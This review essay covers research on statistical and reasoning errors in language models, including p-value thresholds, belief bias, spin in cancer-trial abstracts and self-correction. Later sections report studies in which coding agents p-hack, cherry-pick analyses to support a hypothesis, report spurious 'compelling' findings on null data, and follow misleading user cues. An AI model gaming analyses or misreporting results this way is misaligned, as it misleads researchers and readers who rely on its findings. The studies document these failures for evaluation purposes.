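This gives 0.995 at a p-value of 0.01, 0.9755 at 0.049, 0.9745 at 0.051, and 0.87 at 0.26, the highest p-value tested. Drug A is the better choice in every case, and crossing the significance threshold from 0.049 to 0.051 lowers its chances by 0.1 percentage points.

The formula uses a stated prior to turn a p-value into the probability of a hypothesis. The psychologists in Haller and Krauss's study made the mistake of doing this without stating a prior. A flat prior gives no weight to the possibility that the drugs are exactly equal, and it treats enormous and small differences as equally likely. The statement in the prompt that there were no earlier studies of the drugs encouraged this kind of prior.

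Someone who knows that many new drugs turn out to be no better than old ones could reasonably start from a different prior. Suppose this sceptic puts the chance that the two drugs are equally good at 80%, and that a p-value of about 0.05 is 2.5 times as likely if they differ as if they don't. The odds of a difference then rise from 1:4 to 2.5:4, a probability of about 38%. For this sceptic, it probably isn't true that a new patient is more likely to recover on drug A, and "cannot be determined" is a fair answer.

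That answer accounts for nearly all the models' mistakes on the prediction question. Of about 36,000 answers from the 12 original models, only about 200 were that the drugs were equally good or that drug B was better. So the models rarely gave answers implying that a nonsignificant result proves there is no difference.

But the sceptic's 38% would hardly change between p-values of 0.049 and 0.051, and neither would the answer from any other sensible prior. A model that has to pick one option must switch somewhere, and one that required 97.5% certainty under a flat prior would switch at exactly 0.05, but it would be quite a coincidence if so many models had arrived at that standard independently of the convention. ChatGPT 4o also cited the convention when the researchers asked it to explain its answers, saying that 0.049 was significant at the usual 5% level and that 0.051 was not enough evidence.

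The decision question is a better test because "cannot be determined" wasn't an option. If the drugs cost the same and have the same side effects, even the sceptic should advise drug A, since it is probably at least as good as the other. Yet at a p-value of 0.101, eight of the 12 original models advised drug A in fewer than half the trials, and otherwise nearly always answered that there is no difference. The other four models advised drug A every time.

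### Did one-word answers prevent the models from reasoning?

The prompt required the models to reply with only the name of an option. This makes answers easy to count, but it also stops an ordinary model from working through the problem in writing. Written reasoning greatly reduced belief bias in the syllogism experiments, so the scores here may reflect the models' immediate answers rather than the best they can give.

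The only direct evidence on whether reasoning models do better comes from o3-mini, the one reasoning model in the test, and it did no better than the others. On the prediction question it went from 100 to 0 across the threshold, and on the decision question from 100 to 18. Even with the reminder in the description question, it was right only 15 times out of 100 at a p-value of 0.101, while ChatGPT 4o was right every time.

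Reasoning helps when a model knows the right rule but hasn't used it, as with base rates. If the rule it would reason from is "below 0.05 means an effect", more reasoning may just make it apply that rule more reliably. In Kellogg Insight's *When AI Thinks Too Much Like a Human* (2025), McShane offers another guess, that newer models are better at imitating human responses. One small model from January 2025 isn't enough evidence to settle the question, and the team didn't try asking the ordinary models to reason step by step before answering.

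All 13 models are now well behind the best, and nobody seems to have published results for the three questions on 2026 models. Current models do very well on base-rate problems that older ones got wrong, so they may have improved on these questions too. But the improvement may not extend to p-values, because developers can easily reward a model for calculating the right answer to a base-rate problem, such as 7.8%, and there is no agreed answer about what to conclude from a p-value of 0.051.

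### Right verdicts, faulty explanations

Most of the more recent evidence comes from a different task, in which models judge statements about statistics instead of interpreting a result. Models are much better at this task.

*Better ask ChatGPT?!* (Weise, Stenzhorn and Wagenpfeil, 2025) tested models on 26 false statements from the list by Greenland, Senn and colleagues. When asked only whether each statement was true, GPT-4 rejected 88% of them, and two Llama models rejected 65% each. When told that the statement was about significance testing, all three rejected at least 96%. The German statistics teachers had rejected about two-thirds of the six statements they were given. The statements were different, but even GPT-4, an old model, seems to have learned the textbook corrections better than many people who teach the subject.

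GPT-4 was better at rejecting the statements than at explaining why they were wrong. With the better prompt, it rejected 96% of them but gave a fully correct explanation for only 85%. With the bare question, it rejected 88% and gave a fully correct explanation for 69%.

*Classifying 25 Misinterpretations of Statistical Tests* reports a similar test, run in 2026 on six model configurations with 25 false statements. The models rejected most of the statements. A model given all 25 at once tended to accept a few, often the same ones each time. Models made far fewer mistakes when they received the statements one at a time, and some configurations made none.

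But a model that correctly rejected a false statement often introduced a new fallacy in its explanation. In an invented example, a model rightly rejects the claim that a p-value of 0.20 proves a drug useless, then adds that a p-value below 0.05 would mean the drug's effect is real. The researchers found that explanations often applied thresholds by rote, gave the null hypothesis special status, played down the test's assumptions and mixed incompatible theories of statistics.

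Every statement in these tests is false, so a model that answered "false" to everything would get a perfect score. In Weise and colleagues' test, only Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest of the three models, got a perfect score. A tendency to answer "false" may therefore explain part of the models' success, and adding some true statements would show how much of it.

The number of new fallacies found also depends on how strict the marker is. In 2024, Rovetta and Mansournia went through early chatbots' explanations line by line in *Are ChatGPT and Copilot Reliable for Health Education on Statistical Testing?* and found many of the same faults. Some of their criticisms are plainly fair. For example, ChatGPT 3.5 defined the p-value almost correctly but left out the assumptions behind the test. But they also called it completely wrong to say that confidence intervals, the ranges that researchers report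 around an estimate, take account of sampling variability, a statement many statisticians would accept. Their reason is that samples also vary in ways the statistical model doesn't cover.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) points the same way, though. No model came close to a perfect score on four statistics exams, and some answers followed the right procedure but were misleading about the concepts. Someone who asks a model whether a sentence about a p-value is correct will therefore usually get the right answer, but may pick up a different misconception from the explanation.

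### Choosing and running the tests

People and models don't make the same mistakes in every part of statistics. In *Are Large Language Models Good Statisticians?*, Zhu, Du and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark called StatQA. Each question comes with a description of a data table, and the task is to pick the relevant columns and every suitable statistical method. An answer counts only if it is exactly right. GPT-4o scored highest among the models without special training, at 64.83%, while Llama 2 7B scored 8% when given no examples.

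Six postgraduates, three of them in statistics, answered 117 of the questions. They mostly confused one type of task with another, for instance by choosing a test of variance for a question about correlation. The models more often identified the type of task correctly but chose methods whose requirements the data didn't meet, such as a test that assumes a bell-shaped distribution on data that don't have one. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people and models could complement each other because their errors differ.

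StatQA compared old models with only six people, so it is weak evidence about how people compare with today's models. It does show that models can resemble people in how they read p-values without resembling them in how they choose tests. The models' weakness at choosing tests was fairly easy to reduce. When Zhu and colleagues trained a small Llama 3 model on similar questions with correct answers, it beat GPT-4o.

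Models now also work as data analysts, running tests and drawing conclusions themselves. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) examines how these agents behave on data with no real effect. The agents sometimes reported an effect anyway, and two mistakes caused the vast majority of these false findings.

One error was to read a high p-value as strong significance, which is the reverse of what it means. Researchers misread p-values in many ways, but this isn't one of the common ones.

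The other mistake is very common among people. The agent tried several statistical models and accepted the one with the most significant result. If there is no effect, a single test has a 5% chance of a p-value below 0.05, but five independent tests have about a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of producing at least one. Tests on the same data are usually correlated, so the real figure would be lower, though still above 5%. Every test and the reported p-value can be correct, but an auditor who sees only the reported test can't know about the other four.

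## Do the errors come from human text?

A coding agent that runs five tests and reports only the most significant result is doing what many researchers do. It may have learned this from their papers. But it may also be producing the finding its user asked for, and in that case training it on text without this error wouldn't help.

The same doubt applies to belief bias, logical illusions, base-rate neglect and misread p-values.

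### Five explanations

| Why a model makes a human-like error | What this predicts |
|---|---|
| It copied fallacious text | The error weakens if developers remove the passages that commit it and retrain |
| It learned a human shortcut that usually works | Removing those passages changes little, but adding problems on which the shortcut fails weakens the error |
| It absorbed raters' preferences | The error appears or grows when developers train on human ratings |
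| It agrees with the user | The error follows the user's wishes, in whichever direction, and disappears when the question is neutral |
| It found the same shortcut independently | A learner that has never seen human reasoning also makes the error if the task rewards the shortcut |

A model inherits an error if it copies it, absorbs it from raters' preferences, or learns the human shortcut that produces it, as in the erotetic theory, but not if it finds the shortcut independently. Agreement with the user is a borderline case, because human ratings may cause it.

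The same error can have several causes. A model could learn a weak shortcut from text, and raters could then reward it for using the shortcut more.

### Before and after instruction tuning

In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) compared pretrained models with instruction-tuned versions, some of which were also trained on human feedback. They tested belief bias and two biases in choice, including the certainty effect. Many people prefer a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000, although the second choice is the first with both chances divided by four.

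A bias score measured how much more often a model gave a particular answer when the question contained the bait than when it didn't. For belief bias, the researchers compared arguments about real things, where belief favored the right answer, with arguments about made-up ones ("All zint are thade"). A score of 0 means no bias, and 1 means the strongest possible bias in the same direction as humans.

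| | GPT-3, then text-davinci-003 | T5, then Flan-T5 | Mistral, then Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00, then 0.67 | 0.09, then 0.17 | 0.03, then 0.29 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.00, then 0.21 | −0.03, then 0.50 | 0.01, then 0.26 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.04, then 0.65 | 0.03, then 0.39 | 0.05, then 0.31 |

The scores rose in every case. Results were mixed for the other bias in choice, the decoy effect, in which an option that nobody should want makes a similar, better option look attractive. Itzhak and colleagues concluded that tuning introduces biases or amplifies existing ones, which would suggest that the example answers or the raters are the source.

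But a score near zero doesn't show that a pretrained model reasons well, because a model that can't follow the question and calls every argument valid also scores 0. The researchers also took the tuned models' answers from the text they wrote, while for the pretrained models they used whichever of several candidate answers the model rated most likely. Some of the increase may therefore come from the models learning to do the task at all.

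Tuning doesn't always make models more biased, either. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) contrasts this result with Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski's finding that intuitive mistakes became less common with ChatGPT.

### Swapping the instruction data

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and Belinkov tried to separate pretraining from instruction tuning with a method they call cross-tuning:

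1. They took two pretrained models, T5 and OLMo, whose biases had changed in different ways when their developers tuned them.
2. They tuned each model on its own instruction data and, separately, on the other's. T5's data, Flan, covers more than 1,000 language tasks in a question-and-answer format. OLMo's data, Tulu-2, consists of conversations between users and an assistant.
3. They repeated each of the four combinations with three random seeds, which change such things as the order of the examples. This produced 12 models.
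4. They scored every model on 32 biases and compared the resulting lists of 32 numbers.

If the instruction data cause the biases, models tuned on the same instruction data should have similar biases. If the biases come from pretraining, models that started from the same pretrained model should have similar biases, whatever data they were tuned on.

The team measured how well each way of grouping the models fitted the scores. For each model, the measure is:

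silhouette = (average distance to the other group − average distance to its own group) ÷ the larger of the two distances

A grouping that separates the models perfectly scores 1, and a meaningless one scores about 0. Grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104, grouping by instruction data 0.028 and random grouping 0.014. Only the score for pretrained model was statistically significant. When the team compared the models on 6,000 individual scenarios instead of 32 averages, grouping by pretrained model scored 0.066 and grouping by instruction data 0.034, and both were significant.

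Pretraining therefore mattered more than instruction data, but all these groupings are weak. Across the 32 biases, models with different pretraining were on average only about 12% further apart than models with the same pretraining. For instruction data, the difference was about 4%. The random seed also had a large effect on some biases. Three copies of T5, all tuned on Flan with different seeds, scored −0.04, −0.08 and 0.67 for favouring their own group.

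The result for belief bias was much clearer. In the developers' own versions, tuning had raised T5's score for valid arguments from −0.03 to 0.50 and lowered OLMo's from 0.04 to −0.32. The next table shows the averages after cross-tuning.

| Belief bias, valid arguments | Tuned on Tulu-2 | Tuned on Flan |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo | −0.20 | −0.23 |
| T5 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

Swapping the instruction data changed the score by 0.02 or 0.03, while swapping the pretrained model changed it by about 0.3.

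One result in the table is also a problem for the team's conclusion. T5 tuned on Flan should show roughly the same bias as Flan-T5, but it scored 0.10 on this measure and Flan-T5 scored 0.50. To save computing power, the team had cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000 and used LoRA, which trains a small set of added numbers and leaves the original model unchanged. The experiment may therefore understate how much full instruction tuning contributes to the bias.

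The models also moved in opposite directions only on valid arguments. On invalid ones, the developers' tuning raised both models' scores, from 0.03 to 0.39 in T5 and from 0.00 to 0.53 in OLMo. OLMo's pair of scores may not reflect belief, because a model that answers "invalid" more often about real things than about made-up ones would also get a negative score on valid arguments and a positive score on invalid ones.

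### Pretraining is more than text

Even if the biases come from pretraining, the text may not be the cause. T5 and OLMo differ in size, architecture and training task as well as in training text. OLMo learned to predict the next token, while T5 learned to fill in gaps in text.

The team also examined six models that other groups had built on Llama 2 and Mistral, and these again grouped by pretrained model. Architecture is a less likely explanation for this grouping, because Llama 2 and Mistral are similar in size and design. But their developers haven't published the training text, so outsiders can't check whether it differs in any relevant way. All four pretrained models are also small and old.

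T5 and OLMo both learned mostly from web pages that people wrote, but on valid arguments only T5 showed belief bias. If human text simply passed on the bias, both models should have shown it. One body of text might contain more of the fallacy than the other, but the team didn't count fallacies in either, and says it is still unclear how pretraining produces biases. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* nevertheless cites the experiment to support the claim that models inherit biases from cognitive errors in human language. The experiment supports only the conclusion that something present before instruction tuning affects which biases appear afterwards.

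### The experiment that would settle it

To test whether text causes an error, researchers could pick one fallacy, such as concluding from a p-value of 0.20 that a drug doesn't work, and train the same model from scratch on different versions of the same text:

- the full text
- the text without the passages that commit the fallacy
- the text without an equal number of similar passages that reason correctly
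- the full text plus worked examples in which the fallacy gives a wrong answer

Every version would then get the same instruction tuning, with several random seeds, and answer the same new, neutrally worded questions. If removing the fallacious passages reduced the error more than removing the sound ones, the model must have been copying the error. If only the worked examples reduced it, the model probably learned a shortcut from mostly correct reasoning. If the error also appeared in a model trained on artificial data containing no human reasoning, human text wouldn't be necessary to produce it.

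Itzhak, Stanovsky and Belinkov considered pretraining one model on different bodies of text but rejected the idea as costly and unrealistic. Finding the fallacious passages would also be hard, because there is so much text that a language model would have to sort it, and the model might miss errors it makes itself. It would also have to keep textbooks that quote a fallacy in order to warn against it.

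Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, studied the arbitrary choices made by the smaller, 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 across its published training stages. When they asked the instruction-tuned model 30 times to choose a random popular butterfly, it always answered "Monarch". They called a preference deep if it usually persisted when they put the question differently, for example by asking which butterfly should go on a birthday invitation. The model still chose "Monarch" in 93% of these scenarios. Its preference for 42 as a random number was shallow, falling from 73% of answers to 13%.

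The model had a deep preference on 9.8% of 4,442 such questions after pretraining and on 12.6% at the end of training. Shallow preferences rose from 8.0% to 38.9%. Deep preferences were also harder to remove. Further training to make the answers more varied reduced them by 4.5 percentage points and shallow ones by 10.3.

This fits the cross-tuning result, since the most stable tendencies were mostly there before instruction tuning. But no butterfly is right or wrong, so these preferences aren't reasoning errors, which may develop differently. Vo and colleagues also searched the instruction data for the sources of the model's preferences and could trace only a small fraction to a particular example. They didn't pretrain a new model on altered text.

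### When the user wants a particular result

Some errors depend on what the user asks for. In *Reporting Under Pressure*, Balani and Panda (2026) gave a model summaries of four studies and asked for either a balanced reading, an honest one, a brutally critical one that looked only for weaknesses, or the most persuasive case that the findings mattered. The model answered each of the 16 combinations 30 times. Another language model, given the correct interpretation, judged whether each conclusion was wrong. The table shows the percentage of wrong conclusions.

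| Study | Balanced | Honest | Brutally critical | Persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect | 0 | 0 | 97 | 3 |
| Difference explained by another factor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Large study, no effect | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Small study, inconclusive | 3 | 13 | 70 | 100 |

The model interpreted the real effect correctly all 30 times when the request was balanced, so it had a sound method for reading those results. When the user wanted criticism, it used details like the sample size and the suspiciously even results to cast doubt on a real finding. Having fewer statistical fallacies in the training text wouldn't obviously prevent this.

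The 100% is harder to interpret. In most of those answers, the model correctly declined to claim a positive effect, but then said the small study was good evidence of no effect. Researchers often make the same mistake with large p-values. The user had asked for a positive case, so the model wasn't simply telling the user what they wanted to hear. It may have overcorrected while resisting that pressure, though this is a guess. Each percentage comes from repeating a single prompt, so the results are also weak evidence of how common such errors are in general.

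Coding agents can do more damage because they choose the analysis as well as describe it. *Do Claude Code and Codex p-Hack?* (Asher, Malzahn and colleagues, 2026) gave two agents data from four published political science studies that had found little or no effect. According to Balani and Panda's summary, the agents refused direct requests for significant results as scientific misconduct, and their estimates stayed stable. But when the prompt presented a search through many analyses as a way of reporting uncertainty, they searched systematically and produced inflated results. The inflation was greater where the study's design left more choices open.

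Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, found that an agent's conclusion can change while its estimates stay nearly the same. They asked Claude Code and Codex to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, with 20 runs for each agent and prompt. With a neutral prompt, Claude Code concluded that the data supported the hypothesis in 2 runs. When the prompt told it to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis, it reached that conclusion in 18. Its estimates were much the same in both cases. The main change was that fewer reports applied a standard set in advance. Ten of the neutral reports quoted one, such as requiring at least four of six estimates to be negative and significant, but only two of the others did. Codex went from 3 supportive conclusions to 5, so this kind of compliance varies a lot between agents.

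When the agents were simply told that they believed the hypothesis, their average estimates did not detectably change. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) got a different result on the same question in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*. They gave agents opposing beliefs about immigration, and the two sides' reported estimates differed by 0.020, compared with 0.028 among human research teams with opposing views.

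The studies' designs probably explain much of the disagreement. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the estimates from each run. Miao and colleagues made each agent fit 100 statistical models in ten rounds, seeing the results as it went, and then choose one to report. Agents assigned to opposing sides started with nearly identical estimates but diverged over the rounds, and their final choices widened the gap. They also reached opposing conclusions on shuffled data that contained no real relationship. These agents may well have learned from human text how a committed researcher argues, but they argued for whichever side the prompt assigned.

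Selection of this kind is common in current models. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time and GPT-6.1-Sol 88%, compared with the 5% expected from a single test chosen in advance.

To find out whether an agent's choice of analysis depends on the results, Gunsilius and colleagues rerun the agent on many subsamples of the data and calculate:

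selection ratio = how often it chooses the analysis when the result looks good ÷ how often it chooses the analysis overall

A ratio of 1 means that the results had no influence on the choice. GPT-6-Luna scored 2.42 on data about immigration and welfare, even though it had explicitly tried to limit its own search. By Bayes' rule, multiplying the reported p-value by the ratio corrects for the selection, so here a p-value of 0.03 becomes about 0.07. The correction works whatever caused the selection, but it can't show how much of the selection came from the request for a "compelling" finding and how much the agent would have done anyway.

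### Why models agree with users

Human raters seem an obvious source of models' agreeableness, since people like answers that agree with them. Balani and Panda cite earlier work that traced part of it to raters who rewarded agreement over correctness.

But raters don't explain all of it. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied models that drop a correct multiple-choice answer after a misleading cue, such as the user saying "I think the answer is B". Much of the effect depended on a few attention heads, the components that control which earlier words a model draws on. In three models, resetting eight heads to their state without the cue reversed 69% to 92% of the switched answers, while resetting eight random heads reversed at most 8%.

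These heads were already present after pretraining. The team tuned a pretrained Llama model on only about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing a misleading cue, and it followed such cues in chat at least as often as a model tuned on 939,000 examples. The influence of cues also grew during the final stage of training in 12 of 13 comparisons. The reward at that stage came from automatic checks of the answers, so raters' preference for agreement can't have directly caused the increase.

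*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reports that pretrained models almost never follow misleading cues. Four of its five pretrained models switched answers on only about 0.2% to 4% as many question pairs as their tuned versions. The question format may explain why this result conflicts with others. Gupta and colleagues found that most pretrained models rarely answer correctly in a chat format, which leaves few correct answers for a cue to change. In plain text, pretrained models often followed the cues, and in four of six model families they did so significantly more than the tuned versions. The near-zero bias scores of pretrained models in 2023 could have a similar cause.

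Rewording the request is a simple way to check whether a model made an error because it was agreeing with the user. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same content as questions and as statements of belief. The models showed almost no tendency to flatter or agree with the user when the input was a question.

Most of the experiments on syllogisms, card problems, base rates and p-values used neutral questions. McShane and colleagues' prompts, for example, didn't hint that the user preferred either drug, yet most of the models changed their answers when the p-value crossed 0.05. A tendency to agree with the user can't explain that result, but it might affect a model's answer when a researcher asks it to check a paper and mentions hoping that the finding will hold up.

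## Can a model recognise an error that it commits itself?

A model that changes its answer when a p-value crosses 0.05 may also have learned, from a textbook, that this is a mistake. Whether it can find the mistake in someone else's paper depends on more than whether it makes the mistake itself. Three abilities are involved:

- avoiding the error in its own work
- naming the error when someone asks about it
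- looking for the error when nobody has mentioned it

People who know which error to ask about have probably already found it. An auditor usually gets a spreadsheet or paper to check and has to work out what to ask.

A model can name an error and still commit it. ChatGPT-4o shows omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by action as worse than equal harm caused by inaction. According to *Could you be wrong* (2025), it can describe this bias in detail and recognise it in its own answers.

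### Errors that nobody mentions

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, measured how much difference it makes to ask a model to check a problem for errors. They put a flaw into each of 1,200 mathematics problems. In one, a library has 50 books, half of them in English, 10% in German and the rest in Spanish, but another sentence gives the German share as 20%. A model that misses the contradiction may answer that there are 20 Spanish books.

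Fifteen models tried each problem with and without an instruction to check the premises for errors. The table shows the percentage of flaws that some of these models pointed out.

| Model | No instruction | Told to check |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11.0 | 57.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 28.2 | 73.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.5 | 68.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.2 | 69.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 38.2 | 77.9 |
| o4-mini | 4.0 | 74.2 |

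OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini ranked last of the 15 models without the instruction and second with it. A model's skill at finding flaws therefore doesn't reliably predict whether it will mention one unasked. Some reasoning models noticed a contradiction while working but left it out of their answers, so part of the problem is a failure to report flaws.

These results are fairly encouraging for auditing, because an auditor is also asked to check for errors. However, Li and colleagues didn't try the instruction on problems without errors, so the results don't show how many false alarms it causes.

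The instruction also helps less in longer tasks. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), prompting two models to verify the content of manuscripts raised their detection of known errors from 12.1% to 22.2%. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), agents had to notice faulty results from their software tools while carrying out a plan. Telling them to check each result made no detectable difference. When nothing signalled the fault, they caught 60.6% of faults without the instruction and 59.6% with it.

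Missing an error once is weak evidence that a model can't recognise it. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) describes a single case in which a model immediately noticed three of five faults planted in a chemistry procedure, including a yield above 100%. It found the other two in its next reply, before anyone had asked for an audit.

### Spin in cancer trials

*Spin* is wording that makes a failed trial sound successful. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 22 models could detect spin and whether it affected their judgment.

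The study used 30 pairs of abstracts from an earlier experiment on cancer doctors and researchers. Every abstract reported a trial that found no significant effect on its main outcomes. One abstract in each pair contained spin, and the other was a version that researchers had rewritten to remove it.

In one pair, the cancer typically took 5.4 months to get worse on treatment A and 3.4 months on treatment B, with a p-value of 0.43. The spun abstract concludes that A was "at least as effective" as B, with results slightly in A's favour, while the rewritten one concludes that A was not more effective.

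In the detection task, each model received an explanation of spin and had to judge whether an abstract contained it. The models were right 67% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, at 97%.

A separate prompt didn't mention spin. It asked how likely treatment A was to benefit patients, on a scale from 0 to 10. The effect of spin is then:

effect of spin = average rating of the spun abstracts − average rating of the rewritten ones

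Spin raised the experts' ratings by 0.71 points and the average model's by 3.38. It raised every model's ratings more than the experts', including those of the six models that were more than 80% accurate at detecting it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could identify nearly all the spun abstracts, but spin still raised its ratings.

Part of the 3.38 difference in the models' ratings may be reasonable, because the two abstracts in a pair don't always give the same numbers. The rewritten abstracts may also be too negative. A p-value of 0.43 doesn't show that A is no better than B, so "not more effective" could lead a reader to rate A too low. But the experts read the same abstracts, so neither point explains why the models' ratings changed almost five times as much as theirs. A better defence of the models is that the prompt allowed only a number as the answer, so ordinary models couldn't reason in writing.

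The spin also remained when the models rewrote the abstracts for ordinary readers. The prompt was written as if by a parent who wanted to explain the passage to a child of about ten. Three models rated the treatment from these summaries, and their ratings were higher when the original abstract was spun, by 2.47 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.59 for GPT-4o Mini and 4.32 for OpenBioLLM 70B, a medical model. Spin affects these judges too, and no parents took part, so the size of the effect on people is unknown.

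### Prompts that reduce the effect

Yun and colleagues tried three corrective prompts. Each explained spin and told the model to be more sceptical of abstracts that contained it.

| Prompt | Effect of spin on rated benefit |
|---|---|
| Original prompt | 3.38 |
| Includes the model's own earlier verdict on whether there is spin | 2.59 |
| Includes the correct verdict | 1.94 |
| Asks the model to judge whether there is spin and then rate the benefit | 1.14 |

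Oddly, asking models for a verdict worked better than giving them the correct one. Part of the improvement may just be general caution. In a published example, the combined prompt lowered GPT-4o Mini's rating of a spun abstract from 7 to 4, but also lowered its rating of the rewritten version from 3 to 2.

The remedies worked less well on 150 more abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research. GPT-4o wrote the versions without spin, and may not have removed all of it. The models detected spin 60% of the time, and its effect on their ratings was 1.99 points. Giving them their own verdicts, which were often wrong, didn't reduce the effect (2.00), while giving them the correct ones reduced it to 1.05.

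All these prompts also depend on somebody already suspecting spin. A user who only wants a plain summary of a trial has no reason to add a warning about spin.

### Newer tests of spin

The best-known models in this experiment, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now about two years old. Later publications mostly test detection, and they use old models too.

In *Characterizing Spin in Psychiatric Clinical Research Literature Using Large Language Models*, Perlis (2025) gave GPT-4 Turbo a definition of spin and a list of its types. The model was right 95.8% of the time on 60 abstracts from the same earlier experiment. It caught every spun abstract and wrongly flagged about 9% of the others. The 67% average therefore reflects the weaker models and the short prompt as much as it reflects what language models can do.

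In *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*, Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could tell if a cancer trial had met its primary end point, the main outcome it set out to test. Across 250 trials, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 answered correctly for 92% from the conclusions alone and for 97% from the title and full abstract.

In ten trials, o1 wrongly judged that a failed trial had succeeded when it read only the conclusions, but judged correctly when it read the full abstract. Six of these conclusions didn't mention the primary end point. In two others, the wording wasn't misleading, but o1 couldn't tell which treatment was the new one. The full abstracts still contained the misleading conclusions, so o1 could evidently disregard them when it had the results and a clear question. "Would this treatment benefit patients?" is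 a vaguer question, so favourable wording can influence the answer more easily.

*Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026) covered only one ingredient of spin, the reporting of a different outcome from the planned one. Three small open models, deciding by vote, correctly judged whether the outcomes matched in 90% of pairs. Always answering "different" would have scored 79%. The benefit-rating experiment shows that a model can detect spin and still be influenced by it, but nobody seems to have repeated it with 2026 models, so the size of this gap today is unclear.

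### When a model condemns a sound method

A model auditor can also fail by rejecting good reasoning. Vitali and Banaji, whose models estimated which of two hospital workers was the doctor, ran five experiments with over 5,000 trials on GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They were repeating earlier experiments on people. In the last one, each model did two tasks in the same conversation:

1. It learned that a man and a woman worked for an airline, one as a pilot and the other as a flight attendant. It estimated which was the pilot, and revised the estimate after learning that one of them had spoken to air traffic control.
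2. After some unrelated questions, it learned that a man and a woman had both performed surgery, and that "Person X" thought the man was more likely to be a doctor. It rated this opinion from 1 to 7 for intelligence, accuracy, fairness and justness.

The models' estimates in the first task were close to what Bayes' rule required, but they rated Person X harshly. The median rating was 2 for GPT-4o on all four scales and 1 for Claude, compared with 3 to 4 for people. Vitali and Banaji call this hypocrisy, because Person X had apparently used base rates just as the models had.

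But Person X is right only if nurses sometimes perform surgery. Suppose the odds of being a doctor are 2 to 1 for the man and 1 to 4 for the woman, and that doctors are 20 times as likely as nurses to have performed surgery. If both people have performed surgery, the odds become 40 to 1 and 5 to 1, or about 98% and 83%, so Person X is right. If nurses never perform surgery, both people are certainly doctors and Person X is wrong. In the hospital experiment, the models nearly always answered that nurses never do, so a low rating for accuracy is consistent with that answer.

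That can't be the whole explanation, since a mistake about probability isn't usually unjust. The models also condemned Person X for saying that a man who carved a pig was more likely to be a butcher than a woman who carved one, and for similar claims about firefighters and construction workers. Plenty of people who aren't butchers carve pigs, so the base rate should matter. People judged these claims less harshly, and their ratings of the one about construction workers weren't significantly negative.

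A social norm explains more of this pattern than a failure of statistics does. The models seem to treat comparisons between men and women as objectionable whether or not the numbers support them. A person can, without contradiction, accept a calculation and still think it unfair to judge an individual by it. Vitali and Banaji reply that the models had just made the same kind of judgment, but that doesn't rule out a norm against stating it.

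The accuracy ratings matter most for auditing, because fairness is no reason to mark a correct calculation as wrong. The experiments can't show how much the norm affected those ratings, since all five were about men, women and jobs. Repeating them with the same numbers in a story about two makes of car would help to separate the explanations. If the norm is responsible, an auditor might reject a sound analysis because it uses a base rate for a social group.

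### Producing answers and judging them

A model can be better at producing answers than at judging them, or the other way round.

*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) describes models that matched or beat people at producing answers but lagged behind them at understanding those answers. *The Generative AI Paradox on Evaluation* (2024) gives one example in which GPT-4 answered a question correctly and then misjudged its answer, and another in which it answered wrongly and marked the answer correct. A plausible reason is that a solver needs only one route to the answer, while a judge has to follow whatever route someone else took.

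A model that can define a fallacy may still fail to recognise an example of it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 32 concepts, including psychological biases such as the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. But when asked whether something was an example of a concept they had defined correctly, they were wrong about 27% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Similarly, in the tests on p-values, models correctly rejected false statements but gave fallacious reasons.

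Mancoridis and colleagues asked each model to write an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it separately which one it had written. The two responses conflicted about 32% of the time for GPT-4o and about 1.5% of the time for o3-mini, a reasoning model.

Judging can also be the easier task. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same mistake in two places. In one version, the user says that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, those words are in the model's own reply, and the model has to continue from there. The measure is:

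blind spot = 1 − (success rate when the mistake is in the model's reply ÷ success rate when it is in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its rate of reaching the right answer falls when a mistake is in its own reply instead of the user's message. A model that succeeded 80% of the time with the user's mistakes and 28% with its own would have a blind spot of 65%. The average for 14 models without reasoning training was 64.5%, so they often failed to correct mistakes in their own replies that they could correct in a user's message. Adding "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89%. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot.

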